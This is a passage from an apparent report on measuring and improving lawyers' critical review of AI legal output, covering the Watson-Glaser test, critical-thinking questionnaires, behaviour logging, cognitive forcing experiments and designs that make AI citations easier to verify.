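- judging how well a set of facts supports an inference
- recognising unstated assumptions
- deciding whether a conclusion necessarily follows from its premises
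- weighing evidence to decide whether a generalisation is justified
- telling strong, relevant arguments from weak ones.

An assumptions question gives a statement and asks whether the speaker takes a particular claim for granted. For example, a speaker might say, "The firm should buy this research tool, because its answers link to the cases they cite." The speaker assumes that the links make the tool more useful, but not that the linked cases always support the answers, because the links could be useful even if some lead to cases that don't.

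The test's publisher reports strong results for law. Keane's *Watson-Glaser Validity Evidence* gives a correlation of 0.62 between test scores and final exam grades for 123 trainee barristers, and 0.51 in a further study of 988 people. Among 250 graduates at a major law firm, scores at recruitment had a correlation of 0.44 with performance ratings over the next two years. This means that if we picked two of those graduates at random, the one with the higher test score would also have the better rating about 65% of the time. The firm's recruits scored well above the general population, as Pearson TalentLens' *Watson-Glaser Predictive Validity Study 2013* (2013) notes, so the correlation might have been higher among a more varied group. The wider evidence is less impressive, as Pearson's *Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal* reports correlations with job performance that start at 0.16.

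The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, has used the test on a much larger scale. From 2013 it required all prospective barristers to pass a 60-question, 55-minute version of the Watson-Glaser before starting vocational training. The board's *Bar Course Aptitude Test (BCAT)* (2021) found that each extra mark on the test predicted between 0.32 and 0.37 of a mark more on the training course, after allowing for other factors. Degree class and university predicted results better. Keane claims the test is the better predictor, but the board's analysis covers several years of students, and the board was not selling a test.

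The test also failed as a filter. All but 89 of the 12,663 candidates had eventually passed, yet about a fifth of students on the course failed, withdrew or had not finished. The Bar Standards Board (2022) dropped the requirement in July 2022.

The evaluation also raised doubts about reliability. Among 290 people who failed and retook the test, the correlation between first and second scores was only 0.27. This is partly because their first scores all lay in a narrow band at the bottom, which lowers the correlation. If scores follow a bell curve and about 4% of candidates fail first time, as happened after the regulator raised the pass mark, a correlation of 0.27 among those who failed corresponds to roughly 0.6 among all candidates. That is still well below the 0.9 that the regulator cites as desirable for important decisions. At 0.6, regression to the mean alone would raise the retakers'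 scores by about four to six points, most of their average gain of seven.

None of these studies tested whether high scorers catch more AI errors, and the test may not predict this well. Watson-Glaser candidates reason from the facts in front of them, while a lawyer reading an AI memo also has to ask whether those facts are true and what is missing. A lawyer could reason perfectly from the statement that bankruptcy deadlines are jurisdictional and never look for *Kontrick*. General reasoning ability probably helps a little, as it did for the laypeople in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments.

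### Asking people about their habits

A questionnaire can ask directly about AI use. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, started with 90 possible statements and reduced them to 13, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements form three groups, or factors:

- Verification has five items, such as "I try to check whether AI content is reliable".
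- Motivation has four items about wanting to understand how AI produces its answers.
- Reflection has four items about the effects of AI on society, ethics and the environment.

The total score is the average of the three group averages. Lau and colleagues developed and tested the scale in six studies with 1,341 people, mostly US adults recruited online. The retest samples came largely from a university in Singapore. None of the studies focused on lawyers.

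The three factors were replicated in two new samples, and total scores correlated at 0.70 with a general questionnaire on critical thinking. When people took the scale again, the correlation between their two scores was 0.70 after one week and 0.65 after two weeks. Scores this stable are good enough to compare groups, but not to rank two associates whose scores are close. Total scores did not reliably predict results on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Lau and colleagues attribute this to the fact that results on that test depend on numeracy and on whether people have seen the questions before.

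They then gave 191 people a task closer to real AI use, in which a chatbot presented 12 statements, half of them false. Six statements came with a link to a relevant page, and the others had no link, a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. Participants marked each statement "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Unsure". Those who scored one point higher on the scale were, on average, about seven percentage points more accurate, but the scale explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy between people. If two participants were picked at random, the one with the higher scale score would be more accurate about 58% of the time.

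The scale predicted accuracy best when the chatbot gave no useful link. Lau and colleagues conclude that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere, but they relied on participants' own reports of how much they had checked. High scorers may instead have been more willing to commit to an answer. "Unsure" always counted as wrong, so guessing every time would get about half the statements right and answering "unsure" every time would get none. "Unsure" is often the correct answer for a lawyer who has not yet found any authority.

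This scale has two further problems for a firm. The first is that its lawyers know they are supposed to check, and they have more reason than anonymous online workers to give their employer the expected answer. Lau and colleagues found almost no link between scores and the desire to look good, but they tested this only on online workers. The second problem is that a third of the total score comes from reflection on matters such as AI's environmental impact, which has little to do with whether a cited case supports a brief. The five verification items are more relevant.

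Lee and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, asked about specific tasks instead of general habits. They surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work at least weekly and collected 936 examples of tasks. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically and whether AI had made six kinds of mental activity, such as analysing and evaluating, take more or less effort. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. Many said they had moved from doing the work to overseeing it.

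Campus Technology's *Study* (2025) covered the survey under the headline "Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking". AI may have that effect, but the survey cannot establish it, because people may trust AI most on easy tasks that need little thought. The ease of the task would then explain both their trust in AI and how little thinking they report. According to a workshop summary, *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), research into which features of AI cause changes in critical thinking is still under way.

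Asking people how hard they thought has limits that a larger sample would not remove. Lee and colleagues asked about visible signs of critical thinking because people find it difficult to observe and report the thinking itself. They also gave participants examples beforehand, such as checking the tone of an email, which made the question clearer but may have led people to remember or claim similar checks. Reports of "less effort" are ambiguous because a lawyer could give the same answer whether AI arranged the chronology and left her free to think about the argument, or she stopped thinking about the argument. People also cannot report failing to check an answer if they never realised it needed checking.

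### Recording the work

Software can record what lawyers do while they review an AI answer, so researchers don't have to rely on what the lawyers remember. The most obvious thing to record is which sources they open. But a lawyer can open *Taylor* in a browser tab and never read it, or leave it closed because she read it last week. If a firm rewards associates for opening sources, they will open more of them without necessarily reading them.

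Recording how long each source stays open is better at ruling out a careful reading than at confirming one. If a twenty-page opinion was open for forty seconds, the lawyer did not read all of it on screen, but if it was open for twenty minutes, she may have read it or been doing something else. A short time can be enough when she only needs to confirm a quotation.

Working faster does not necessarily mean thinking less. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students analysed legal complaints with AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone made no difference. The highlighting may have saved students from searching for the important passages.

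Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI reduced their time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint, and they said it made them trust the summaries more. They may have found the evidence faster or checked less of it. Time alone can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers also have to plant errors and see whether reviewers still catch them.

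Edits are easy to collect because a word processor can save every version. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores measures based on how similar a person's text is to the AI's. In legal work, similarity can be misleading. Suppose the AI wrongly writes "The deadline is jurisdictional." A lawyer could change this to "The time limit goes to the court's power to hear the matter," replacing nearly every word but keeping the mistake, or could correct it just by inserting "not." Researchers therefore need to know which claims changed as well as how much of the text changed.

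An eye tracker records where on the screen a person looks and for how long. It can show that a lawyer's gaze moved from a sentence in the AI's answer to the matching passage in a case and back, which is much better evidence that the lawyer compared them than an open tab is. But people can look at a paragraph while thinking about something else, and a lawyer who understands a passage at once may spend less time looking at it than one who is confused. The equipment also misses printed documents and conversations with colleagues.

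Thinking aloud comes closest to recording the reasoning. The lawyer says what is going through her mind as she works, and researchers note when she questions a claim or considers an alternative. This can reveal why she did not open a source. However, talking slows people down, and experts often recognise a problem without being able to say how. If the researcher keeps asking for reasons, the lawyer may also become more careful than she is in her normal work.

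### Grading the reasons blind

A cheaper option is to have lawyers write a few sentences on why they accepted or rejected each important claim. Graders should not know who wrote the reasons or whether the writer used AI. They should also grade the reasons before learning whether the decision was right, since a correct answer tends to make weak reasons look better. A lawyer who wrote "accepted because the citation looked right" would then get a low mark even if the cited case fully supported the claim.

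The grading criteria can come from legal education. Moppett (2025), in *Preparing Students for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, lists skills such as framing issues, picking out relevant details, ignoring distractions, assessing possible solutions and working out likely consequences. For answers that rely on AI output, a firm would also grade whether the writer consulted an independent source and looked for contrary authority. Two people should grade each answer separately, and the firm should check how often they agree before using the marks.

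AI could do some of this grading. Lau and colleagues had GPT-4o mark short written reflections and compared its marks with those of Claude Opus 4.1. Agreement was 0.79, where 1 would be perfect. The two models graded similarly, but experienced lawyers might have graded differently.

One weakness of written reasons is that people can compose them after the decision. An associate who accepted a claim on instinct can later write a respectable justification, or have a chatbot write one. Having lawyers write their reasons under supervision, as they decide, reduces both risks. Even honest writers will leave things out, because they cannot explain choices they did not notice making. In Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments*, a judge describes how reading a law clerk's memo involves many small decisions about facts, framing and authority that nobody stops to examine.

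### What a fitted model could separate

In *Measuring & Promoting Critical Thinking Regarding Legal AI Decision Support Systems*, the law professor Assaf Hamdani and the industrial engineering professor Goren Gordon, both at Tel Aviv University, aim to develop a quantitative, model-based tool that uses AI to measure critical thinking about legal AI, and verified interventions that promote it. Their project description gives no details of the model. They say they are collecting data and will share results shortly, but they do not appear to have published any since.

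Measuring critical thinking while promoting it makes sense, because nobody can tell whether an intervention works without a good measure. But the evaluation can become circular. If a course teaches lawyers to open every source and the measure counts opened sources, scores will rise whether or not anyone thinks harder. The test should include some tasks that lawyers did not practice in the course.

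In general, a fitted model starts from many decisions by the same person and estimates what influenced them. A simple version, which is only an illustration and not the Tel Aviv model, could describe how strongly a lawyer leans towards accepting a legal statement as

lean = *b* + *w* × advice + *e* × evidence.

Here *b* is her prior belief, *w* is the weight she gives to the AI and *e* is her response to other evidence. Advice is 1 if the AI supports the statement, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if she has not seen any advice. Evidence, such as a case she reads for herself, works the same way. A standard formula then converts the lean into a probability of acceptance:

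probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−lean)).

The three lawyers in this table have invented values.

| Lawyer | *b* | *w* | *e* | Accepts with no advice | Accepts when the AI supports it | Accepts when the AI supports it but a case contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 50% | 82% | 18% |
| Q | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 82% | 82% | 18% |
| R | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 50% | 82% | 77% |

All three accept the AI's answer 82% of the time when they have seen only that answer, but for different reasons. Q already believed the statement and ignores the AI. P follows the AI until she finds a case against it. R gives the AI as much weight as P does but barely responds to that case, which matches the definition of automation bias.

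Researchers can separate these influences only if they vary them independently. They need some questions with no advice, some with correct advice and some with wrong advice, and contrary evidence on only part of each set. If supporting cases always appeared alongside the AI's answer, researchers could not use the model to distinguish the influence of the AI from that of the cases. With 20 questions in each condition, the margin of error on the difference between P and R in the last column would be about 25 percentage points, small enough to detect the gap of 59 points but too large to detect a gap of 15.

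A larger *e* is not always better. Lawyers should abandon an AI answer when a binding Supreme Court decision contradicts it, but not because of a passing remark by a court elsewhere. A good test would therefore vary the strength of the contrary evidence and check whether people respond more to stronger evidence.

The model still measures thinking indirectly, through decisions. R may have read the contrary case and misunderstood it, read it and dismissed it, or never opened it. All three would give the same low *e*. A log of the sources R opened and a written reason for the decision would help distinguish them.

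### A test battery for a firm or law school

The following battery combines these methods. Nobody has validated the combination, and the times are estimates. The first two steps come a week before the rest because questions about checking could remind people to check, and people who have just given a first answer could be reluctant to change their minds.

| Step | Minutes | Task | What it records |
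|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Rate the five verification items from Lau and colleagues' scale | Claimed habits |
| 2 | 25 | Answer ten short legal questions without AI and state confidence in each | Prior beliefs |
| 3 | 60 | Review an AI memo on the same topics, with a legal database available | Decisions, sources opened, time and edits |
| 4 | 20 | Explain the decision on five claims chosen by the tester | Reasons, for two blind graders |
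| 5 | 10 | Read new authorities, some strong and some weak, and revise any decision | Response to contrary evidence |

The memo should cite mostly sound authorities, include a few planted errors of different kinds and omit one important case. Participants should know that it may contain mistakes, but not how many. The scoring should count rejections of sound authorities as well as missed errors.

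The results are most useful when they differ between steps. An associate who claims to check everything but opened two sources in an hour has a habit to correct. One who searched thoroughly and reasoned well, but missed that a later court had overruled a case, needs research training more than a warning about AI. One who caught every error but can't explain how may have been lucky, or may be an expert who recognises bad law on sight, and a second memo would help to distinguish the two.

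One session is too short to base a promotion decision on, and lawyers who fear for their jobs will change how they work if they know it is being logged. A firm would do better to report results for groups, give individuals private feedback and repeat the exercise with a new memo six months later. A law school could also include a comparison group that works without AI.

Firms that recruit with the Watson-Glaser test already have their trainees' scores and could compare them with the number of planted errors each trainee catches. With about 85 trainees, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 if one exists.

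## Making lawyers form their own view first

A firm whose lawyers accept too many wrong AI answers can change the software so that they have to think about a question before they can accept the AI's answer. Designers call this cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors who may have settled on a diagnosis too quickly. For AI advice, it has three main variants:

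- Answer first: the lawyer records her own answer, then sees the AI's and decides whether to change hers.
- Wait: the software holds the advice back for a set time, in the hope that she starts working on the question.
- On request: the software shows the advice only if she clicks for it.

Only the first variant requires the lawyer to produce anything. If the system makes her wait for advice, she can read her email in the meantime, and if she has to request the advice, she can do so without having looked at the question.

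### Swapping ingredients with a faulty AI

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested all three variants on 199 US adults recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained them, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. The table shows how well participants identified the right ingredient.

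| | No AI | AI advice shown at once | AI advice with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, and people with no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. The three variants did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people answer first over making them wait.

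Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests a hidden cost. If forcing helped when the AI was wrong but not on average, it must have done some harm when the AI was right. The averages in the table imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to about 67%. That estimate is rough, but if both effects stayed the same however often the AI erred, forcing would raise accuracy only when

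19 × *p* > 5 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 21%,

where *p* is the share of questions the AI gets wrong. For a more accurate tool, the case for forcing depends on wrong answers doing more harm than rejected right ones. In legal work they often do.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the differences were milder than this suggests when the designs were compared directly. Participants found cognitive forcing more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but no more difficult. They also gave it lower ratings for trust and preference, but these differences were not statistically significant. Across all the designs, people who trusted and liked the AI less did better when it was wrong. Some of them may have been sceptical people who would have caught the errors with any design.

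The effect also varied with need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Participants in the upper half followed wrong advice 77% of the time when they saw it at once and 57% with cognitive forcing. In the lower half, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers warn that cognitive forcing may mostly help people who already like to think. But when the AI was wrong, the share who found the right ingredient rose by similar amounts, 21 percentage points in the upper half and 17 in the lower. The upper half also followed wrong advice more often than the lower half, with or without cognitive forcing, so a firm should not assume that associates who enjoy thinking are less likely to follow it.

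### Judging guilt before or after the AI

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) also tested laypeople, but on a task closer to law. They modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating and then confirm or change it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

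In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. They rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave the right rating in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's rating. The others saw the rating first, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement with the rating no longer on the screen.

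On the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong rating. The first group had not yet received any advice, so this gap measures how much the wrong rating lowered the second group's accuracy, not whether judging first protects people from bad advice. Once the first group saw the rating and could revise their answers, their accuracy fell to 43.2%. This was not significantly different from the 34.2% the other group scored when confirming or modifying the same rating.

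Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's rating and 32 were right afterwards, so at least 17 abandoned a correct judgement. Only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, and the remaining 32 chose "medium". The wrong rating seems to have left more people unsure than persuaded. A lawyer might similarly change a sound "this claim is out of time" to "this claim is arguably out of time".

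In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers judged nine cases, three of which came with wrong AI ratings. After seeing the wrong ratings, 31.3% of those who judged first were right on all three cases, compared with 29.5% of the others. That difference has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so judging first could still have a modest benefit.

Forcing helped people choose ingredients but, as far as anyone can tell, did not help them judge defendants. The last screen may explain the difference. In the answer-first version of the meal task, participants could update their own answer. Agudo and colleagues showed participants the AI's rating and asked them to confirm or modify it, so anyone who wanted to keep an earlier judgement had to enter it again. If so, legal software should make the lawyer's own answer the default.

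Agudo and colleagues suggest going further by having a person decide first, an AI give a second opinion to flag possible mistakes, and another person or a committee settle disagreements. They did not test this arrangement. It would be expensive for routine work, but a supervising partner could settle disagreements on important questions.

### Asking what the AI assumed

Another form of cognitive forcing shows people the AI's work but makes them answer a question about it before they accept it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 online participants five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to say what the AI had assumed at one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and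 say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

Participants over-relied less with the assumptions question than with the what-if question, which they found more helpful. Neither question produced a significantly different rate of over-reliance from having no question, although the abstract says that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance most effectively.

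A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, contradicts the raw results. In it, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question. But this analysis also reverses the raw order of all four groups and the effect of planted errors. It may have predicted inaccurate feedback by mistake, in which case the assumptions question did help. Until somebody resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak support for either view.

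### Questioning the lawyer's reasons

The AI-Assisted Critical Thinking framework directs the questions at the user's own reasoning. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) tested it on house prices. In its example, a user predicts with 76% confidence that a house sold for a high price, citing its size and good condition. A statistical model trained on past sales then calculates a confidence of 67% in the same prediction, based on those two facts alone.

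Next, the model looks for facts the user overlooked. Adding the number of bedrooms would raise its confidence by 11 percentage points. Before seeing this figure, the user estimates how much the bedrooms would change her own confidence. She then sees the model's figure and a third one calculated directly from the sales records, and she can revise her prediction. Similar steps test whether her reasons support her prediction and present the best case for a different price. The software never shows the model's own price prediction.

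The experiment had 402 participants, who each made 20 predictions. Participants whose group had an AI got its help on ten of them. The AI was right 80% of the time.

| | Direct recommendation | AI-Assisted Critical Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 67% | 54% |
| Did not give the AI's answer when it was right | 20% | 28% |
| Mental demand (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.9 |

People were significantly more accurate with direct recommendations than when working alone, but not with the critiques. Neither kind of help significantly affected how well people did without it afterwards. Of the 102 participants who compared the critiques with direct recommendations, 75 said they would prefer the recommendations. Some complained of information overload, while others said the critiques made them doubt their answers.

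People who received critiques never saw the AI's prediction and so could not copy it. Some of the reduction in over-reliance may therefore come from hiding the answer rather than from better reasoning. The reduction was also concentrated among people who said they knew something about real estate, were very familiar with AI or had a degree. That is mildly encouraging for lawyers, although comparing many subgroups will produce some differences by chance.

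A lack of data is also a practical obstacle. A model can calculate how much one more bedroom affects a house's price from thousands of similar sales with known prices, but legal arguments rarely come with data like that. A language model could still criticise a lawyer's reasons, but Tian and colleagues consider such feedback broad and generic.

### Evidence for both sides, and provocations

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. A legal version might list authorities for and against the view that a claim is out of time.

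In Tian and colleagues' experiment, this design made people more accurate than working alone. However, when their first answer differed from the AI's hidden one, they switched to the AI's answer 39% of the time, compared with 41% for people who received direct recommendations. Over-reliance did not differ significantly either. Participants could probably tell from the evidence which answer the AI favoured. In legal research, the design also depends on the AI finding the authorities on both sides. If it misses *Kontrick*, the list will be wrong even though it looks balanced.

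Provocations are short critiques that appear next to an AI's suggestions. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) argues that AI should act as a "provocateur" and criticise the user's work. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024) describes a prototype that suggests criteria for a shortlist and points out possible biases or oversights in them. On a legal memo, a provocation might read: "This conclusion rests on one decision from 2011. Has a later court limited it?"

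*It makes you think* (2025) tested provocations on 24 people who were drawing up shortlists. It reports strong qualitative effects, with participants reflecting on their own thinking, but leaves quantifying them to future research, so we do not know whether provocations help people catch errors. Provocations could also cause under-reliance. An AI that can raise a plausible doubt about every authority will sometimes cast doubt on sound ones, and a hurried lawyer may drop a sound authority because defending it takes longer.

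### A limitation question

This example applies the answer-first variant to a limitation period, the deadline for bringing a claim. The client and software are fictional, and nobody has tested this design.

A client in England bought a house in March 2018, relying on a surveyor's report that missed subsidence. She discovered the subsidence in June 2025. In October 2026 she asks whether she can still sue the surveyor for negligence and breach of contract. An AI tool has written a memo, but her lawyer must fill in three fields before the software will open it.

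| Field | The lawyer's entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Six years for both claims, so both expired by March 2024 |
| Best counter-argument | The client could not have known about the subsidence until 2025, so time may run from then |
| Confidence | 70% |

The memo opens next to these entries. It says both claims are open until June 2028 because section 14A of the Limitation Act 1980 allows three years from when the client knew, or should have known, about the damage.

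The lawyer can now see where she and the memo disagree, so she reads section 14A. It applies to actions for "damages for negligence", and courts have held that this does not include claims for breach of contract. The memo is therefore right about the negligence claim, which she first got wrong, and wrong about the contract claim, which she got right. Appropriate reliance here means accepting only the memo's answer on negligence.

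If she had opened the memo first, she might have accepted all of it, especially because the client wants to sue. The counter-argument field guards against the opposite mistake of rejecting all of it. She has already written down the point the memo got right, so she should find it easier to change her mind. The confidence figure becomes more useful over time. If she is right on only half of the questions she marks at 70%, she is overconfident.

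The form should also accept "I don't know". A lawyer who has never dealt with limitation would otherwise have to guess, and might then defend the guess.

### Empty boxes and stubborn answers

A lawyer in a hurry can fill in the form with "six years?" and "none", or copy an answer from another chatbot. Software can check that the fields are filled in, but not whether the lawyer thought about the answers. Lawyers are more likely to take the form seriously if somebody reads their entries, such as a supervising partner who sees them alongside the draft. Even then, they may write for the partner instead of thinking about the question.

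A first answer can also entrench a mistake. Berger and colleagues found that people usually kept a wrong answer even when the AI offered the right one. Answering first doesn't always protect a right answer either, since at least 17 of Agudo and colleagues' participants gave one up after seeing wrong advice. Asking for a counter-argument and a confidence level might reduce both problems by helping the lawyer judge how firmly to hold her view, but this needs testing.

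The Minnesota trial complicates any rule that people should always think first, because students who began with Gemini later wrote better memos without it. Those students were learning an unfamiliar area of law and had little to base a first answer on. A sensible compromise might be to let novices use AI to understand the sources, then have them close it and write down their own answer before they see the AI's conclusion.

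### When the friction is worth it

Filling in the three fields might take five minutes. A lawyer who asks an AI tool 20 questions a day would spend an hour and forty minutes on the form, and would soon look for a way around it. Buçinca and colleagues propose using the strongest designs only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision considerably.

A rough calculation shows which cases those might be. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the form has the same effects as cognitive forcing had in the meal experiment, which is a large assumption. On average, it would turn 0.05 × 0.19, or about 1%, of all answers from wrong to right. It would also turn 0.95 × 0.05, or nearly 5%, from right to wrong. If each of the latter costs an hour of unnecessary research, the average cost per question is

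5 minutes + 0.0475 × 60 minutes ≈ 8 minutes.

The form is then worth using if accepting a wrong answer would do more harm than losing about 8/0.0095 minutes, or 14 hours, of work. Missing a limitation period is easily that harmful, unlike a clumsy sentence in an internal email.

The theory behind AI-Assisted Critical Thinking includes a similar judgement, called a "quick-test", which weighs the stakes, the uncertainty and the time available. Tian and colleagues suggest that either people or software could make this judgement. But lawyers in a hurry will decide that they don't need to think, even though they may be the ones who most need to. Software that steps in only when the AI is uncertain will miss errors the AI makes with high confidence, such as a memo that overlooks *Kontrick*.

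A firm could instead decide in advance which kinds of question lawyers must answer before seeing the AI's answer. Deadlines, issues that could end the case and claims that no contrary authority exists are obvious candidates. The firm could add a small random sample of routine questions to keep lawyers in the habit and to find out whether the step is worth the time. If lawyers' first answers to some type of question are almost always right and the AI agrees with them, the firm can stop requiring first answers for that type.

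## Making AI output easier to check

Cognitive forcing makes an AI answer harder to accept. Designers can also make the answer easier to check. A lawyer with an AI draft in front of her can accept it, check it, or do the work herself. If she thinks only of her own time, and a check would catch any error, she will check when

time to check < time to do the task alone, and

time to check < chance of an error × time the error would cost.

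The verification-value paradox is a problem only where checking stays slow. Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time and an unnoticed error would waste ten hours of a lawyer's time. A check is then worth up to half an hour. If she needs 40 minutes to find the relevant page of a long opinion, she will be tempted to skip the check. If the software opens the opinion at that page and the check takes three minutes, she has good reason to do it.

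### When people bother to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) tested this reasoning with mazes. US adults recruited online had to pick the correct exit from four, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

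In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting made no difference in small mazes, which were easy to solve without help. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people with highlighting accepted fewer wrong exits. The result for medium mazes was in the same direction but too imprecise to be conclusive. In a second experiment, some participants got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). They over-relied about as much as people who got no explanation, presumably because following the list took nearly as much effort as solving the maze.

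The researchers then made the mistakes obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each, so the true rate of accepting wrong exits could still be as high as about 7%, or higher if the 45 decisions were not independent. In another experiment, 114 people over-relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

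Mazes suit this approach unusually well because every wrong answer had a visible flaw, and the highlighting always showed it. An AI answer about bankruptcy deadlines that omits *Kontrick* has no visible flaw for the lawyer to notice. The effort that matters in legal work is the effort of finding the error, which may be much greater than that of reading the answer.

Software can also be pleasant to use without being easy to check. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), users rated an AI tool for literature reviews highly for usability, and 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried it said they would accept its summaries without further checking. They were predicting their own behavior, so the share who would actually skip the check may differ.

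### Links and the documents behind them

The following table applies six common features to the flawed bankruptcy answer.

| Feature | *Vellacourt*, invented | *Taylor*, real but no support for the conclusion | *Kontrick*, missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the case | Exposed, because there is no case to open | Hidden until the lawyer reads the opinion | Hidden |
| Supporting passage beside the claim | Exposed, if the software copies passages from a case database | Exposed, if the passage includes enough context | Hidden |
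| Highlighting in the full opinion | Exposed | Exposed, if she reads around the highlights | Hidden |
| AI explanation | Often hidden | Often hidden | Hidden |
| Stated confidence | Exposed only if the figure is low | Exposed only if the figure is low | Hidden |
| Automatic citation check | Exposed | Hidden, if the software checks only that the case exists | Hidden, unless the software also lists later cases |

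A working link proves that a case exists, but the lawyer has to read the case to find out whether it supports the claim. In earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources, and for some health questions the rate was about 7%. In one of these experiments, by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people still over-relied less on answers with sources. Warren and colleagues suggest that the credibility of the sources may have contributed more to this result than their contents. The researchers had chosen good sources, so people's trust in them was well placed. But the name of a Supreme Court case could reassure a lawyer just as much even if the tool had chosen the case badly.

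In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's answer. Each participant judged eight factual claims. For each claim, the AI gave a verdict of true or false, a certainty percentage and two documents that participants could open with a click. Its verdicts were wrong on half the claims. Some participants also got an explanation of the verdict, some got an explanation of the AI's certainty, and the rest got neither.

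Almost two-thirds of participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Easy access to the evidence therefore got people to look at it, but they still used the AI's prediction 36% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 73% when it was right. Lawyers at firms may open the documents less often, because the participants had no other work to do and assessing claims was their whole task.

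People can also check AI output against the wrong source. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with chatbots, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but over-reliance persisted. Some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. Participants also agreed more often with a warm-toned chatbot, specifically when its information was wrong.

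For some lawyers, a link does little to make checking easier. One of the public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* worked outside a defender office, could not afford Westlaw and had only the free database that came with bar membership. If a link led to a page behind a paywall, that lawyer would have to find the case elsewhere.

### A passage, the whole document or an explanation

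Showing the supporting passage next to the claim saves the lawyer from searching for it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared this with two alternatives in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 US adults to check 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. They had planted errors in about 30% of the answers. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

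| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Planted errors caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows are estimates that follow from the two rows above them. If 30% of the answers are wrong, then

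errors caught = (correct judgements − answers accepted + 0.3) / 0.6,

which for the explanation group is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6 ≈ 0.41.

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people with explanations missed more than half of the errors. The signal detection measures described earlier, calculated from these averages, help to show why. Sensitivity (*d′*) is between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups, so people were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The criterion is 1.16 with explanations, compared with 0.35 with the full article and 0.07 with passages, so people who read an explanation had to be much more suspicious of an answer before they rejected it.

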